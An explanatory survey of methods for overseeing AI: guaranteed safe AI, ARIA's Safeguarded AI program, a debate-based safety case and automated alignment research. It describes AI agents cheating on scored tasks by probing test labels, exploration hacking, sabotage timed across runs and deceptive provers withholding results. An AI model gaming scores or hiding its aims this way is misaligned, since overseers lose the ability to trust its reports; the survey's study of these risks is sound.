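It is hard even to write the statement to be proved when an AI gives advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

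### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

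Suppose a warehouse robot must never cross a yellow line. In the world model, the robot's brakes reduce its speed by at least 2 meters per second every second. At speed v it needs at most v²/4 meters to stop, so the verifier has to prove that the control program never lets v² exceed 4d, where d is the distance to the line in meters. Four meters from the line, the robot may travel at 4 meters per second. If spilled water makes the brakes half as effective, the robot needs 8 meters to stop from that speed and ends up 4 meters past the line, even though the proof contains no mistake.

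Dalrymple and colleagues rank the versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through neural networks that nobody can interpret, to models provably derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Ordinary safety testing ranks low because it can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

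In 2024 the verifier looked like a major obstacle, because proving even simple properties of software took highly specialized labor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training an AI prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and be less able to seek power. General-purpose models have since learned to write formal proofs millions of lines long. This makes the labor much less of a problem, but these provers also know a great deal about the outside world.

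### Where the risk goes

Better provers don't make a wrong world model right. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε on each of n steps, a property proved within the model holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this guarantees about 99 percent for 10 steps but only 37 percent for 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is an empirical claim.

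Because people's behavior is hard to predict, the model can include a range of possible human actions, and the verifier can prove that the system is safe for all of them. This works if the range is narrow, but a car that had to be provably safe whatever pedestrians did might not be able to drive at all.

They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a planner needs to be right about only one route to its goal, while a safety proof has to cover every route. Their best reply is that any approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. In the warehouse, a reviewer could read the assumption about the brakes and ask whether it holds on wet floors.

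Research on world models gives some support to both sides. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which systems learn a simplified model of their surroundings and measure how far it departs from the original. But Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety. Errors can also enter through faulty observations, memory or plan execution, and later updates can preserve them.

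Developers writing a specification often replace a vague idea such as harm with something measurable, and a system that optimizes hard for the measurement can satisfy it while doing harm. Specifying the behavior of the whole system instead of its parts sometimes helps. Nobody can define exactly what it means for a driverless car's camera software to recognize a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalize.

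### What had been built by 2026

The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a program that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research funder. Its goal in 2024 was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields behind a "gatekeeper", which would let a system act only with a mathematical guarantee. The program later dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialized AI because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the needed abilities.

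The £18 million set aside for that work went to open-source tools for modeling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now starts with cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between sites such as power stations and water systems. An American military research program offers a good precedent, since its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

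The thesis describes plans and funded research, not a finished AI system with a safety guarantee, and the program runs until the end of 2027. Ammann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The program therefore spends part of its budget on helping people write and audit specifications, and on deciding whose preferences they should reflect, which a proof-checking kernel cannot determine.

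### A safety case based on debate

Other researchers hope to justify trust in an AI system without modeling the world it acts in. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed data center for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data center.

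The agent has learned its work through debate, and the developers have to support four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to debate about as well as they can.
2. Models that debate this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small during use, because training continues on the agent's actual work.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable damage with so few errors.

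People can't judge millions of debates, so an automated judge imitates their verdicts. Its reliability matters most for the claim about wrong answers. The developers would have to show that people judge the final step of a debate without much systematic error, and that the automated judge reproduces their verdicts. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit a bias. Mathematics would be useful because developers can compare people's verdicts with known answers. According to the sketch, though, good results might not carry over to questions without known answers.

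"Honesty" in this argument means giving correct answers, and the rules of debate must make that the best strategy, which they may not always do. Some truths, such as which research idea is promising, may rest on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. A debater might also use one word in two senses in different branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only the last step would miss the switch.

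Training raises a separate problem called exploration hacking. A model might deliberately avoid trying a winning strategy, such as a counterargument it doesn't want people to know about, so that training never reinforces it. The sketch lists ideas for detecting this but no method known to work.

The claim about damage depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1 percent of its actions are bad, and successful sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a hostile agent could keep the same average by taking no bad actions in 99 runs and 100 in the next. Because a low average doesn't rule this out, the developers also need to retrain the agent often and prevent it from coordinating across runs.

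The debate sketch concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases more generally because AI researchers have tended to write them to justify systems they have already built, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, since it begins with how to train the system.

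Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, raise a deeper problem. Debate breaks a claim into steps, like a proof, and combines the verdicts by simple logic. A judgment that an AI system is safe usually has to combine many uncertain studies, which may share the same mistake. Suppose ten studies indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 5 percent. Existing debate protocols have no good way to account for shared errors. Checking each study more carefully wouldn't help, because every study could be correct given the theory.

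### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

If training a model to check proofs also made it better at finding errors in medical or legal arguments, mathematics would offer an easy way to train general-purpose judges. Most of the evidence so far is about models trained to solve problems, which is a different skill from checking proofs.

*Where and What to Reward* (2026) reports that small models trained on chat prompts, with another model scoring their responses, improved at mathematics and code almost as much as models trained on mathematics with an answer checker. When the reward came from an answer checker, however, improvement on open-ended tasks soon leveled off, regardless of the prompts.

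*JURY-RL* (2026) trains a model on mathematics problems by taking the most common answer among its attempts and basing the reward on a formal proof of that answer. The researchers then tested their models on code, following instructions and general knowledge. One model averaged 40.14 percent, 1.88 points more than the same model trained with an answer key, and two others scored about the same as their answer-key versions. Both versions of each model trained on mathematics, so the comparison shows that proofs can replace an answer key without hurting other skills, but not how much the mathematics training helped.

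Even within mathematics, there is some reason for caution about AI judges. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested models that decide whether two answers are equivalent, using cases where a rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed. Models trained specially for this task reached less than 90 percent agreement, mainly because they rejected correct answers. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, reached 92.26 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 95.24 percent. Mahdavi and colleagues suspected that their trained judge had mostly learned to spot poor presentation. They think improving its grasp of the content would take harder proofs and much longer training.

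None of these experiments settles whether proof judges transfer to other fields. A direct test would measure how many flawed arguments in medicine or programming a judge accepts before and after being trained only on proofs. Collections with errors marked by experts, such as FindTheFlaws, would suit this test.

Oversight methods may not transfer either. According to the debate sketch, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, such as the full text of a story. This benefit has not appeared when the judge has as much information as the debaters, or nearly as much. That is usually the case with a written proof, because the judge has all of it and struggles only to follow it. Success with stories is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on proofs, and the reverse is probably true.

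### Automatically scored alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is itself work that AI systems now do. Anthropic tested how well they do it when a program can score the result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

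(new method − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

The score is 0.75 if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, a student trained on correct labels reaches 80 percent, and the new method reaches 75 percent.

The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding tasks, while another good one worked on mathematics but not on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

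The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score, so an agent could change its answer to a single test question and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In coding, they ran the programs. Wen and colleagues therefore used mathematics and coding tasks only to test finished methods, not to let the agents search for them. This complicates the view that mathematics is the natural place to develop oversight, because the features that make answers easy to check also let an agent bypass the weak supervisor it is supposed to learn from.

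*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. For each one, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small model on three to five benchmarks. Each method was measured by the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each benchmark. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero. The agents never saw the test questions, another benchmark stayed hidden from them entirely, and a monitor read their code before each run.

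Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the kind of misbehavior. The best methods also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat the proposals of 28 experienced researchers, though this comparison favors the agents. The researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39.

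In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The test closely resembles a weaker system overseeing a stronger one, except that the results were judged using benchmarks. Anthropic acknowledges that the benchmarks are only proxies, that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure, and that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training.

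The benchmarks play the same role as a formal statement in Lean. Once people have chosen them, agents can search for solutions efficiently, but the search can't show that a low score for deception means the model is honest. Joe Carlsmith suggests in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that AI systems should first automate empirical work of this kind and use it to test and improve oversight methods. That order seems sensible, as long as people use the time they save to check what the scores measure.

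### A proving ground or an easy case?

The argument for testing oversight methods in mathematics is that researchers can find out when a method has failed. Several of the problems they have found this way, such as judges that repeat the same mistake on every reading and provers that learn what a judge overlooks, don't depend on anything specific to mathematics. It would be reckless to assume that these problems are absent from fields where nobody can measure them.

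The opposing view is that success in mathematics is weak evidence about the work that most needs oversight. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can't safely deploy a possibly misaligned AI system to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how relevant it is. Checking a proof requires no such judgment, because its steps either follow or they don't, and its conclusion doesn't depend on how people or machines will behave.

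That view is right that passing every test on proofs shows only that a judge can follow explicit reasoning, not that it can weigh conflicting studies. Failure is usually more informative, because a judge that can't find an error in a complete argument with precise definitions is unlikely to do better when much of the argument is missing.

But mathematics is harder to oversee in some ways. Prover-estimator debate and random spot checks guarantee almost nothing for long proofs, because a single false step can invalidate the whole proof. Either might still work for questions where evidence accumulates and a conclusion can hold despite a few mistakes. Researchers who tested methods only on proofs could discard a method that would have been useful elsewhere.

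### The aims of the prover

A proof checker doesn't rely on the prover's honesty, so a correct proof is not evidence of the prover's aims. A system that wants to help mathematicians and one that is waiting for a chance to deceive them can submit the same proof, and the checker will accept it from either.

Even a long record of valid proofs is poor evidence of good intentions, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs and a deceptive system would gain nothing by submitting them. Such a system might behave differently on work that nobody can check. It could also do harm within the rules, for example by withholding a theorem that exposes a weakness in widely used encryption. Similarly, a verified sorting program can sort every list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger, unless its specification forbids it.

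Dalrymple and colleagues accept this separation and try to prove limits on what a system can do, so that nobody needs to know its aims. The debate sketch proposes training systems to be honest, and lists as an open problem how far honest answers lead to well-intentioned actions.
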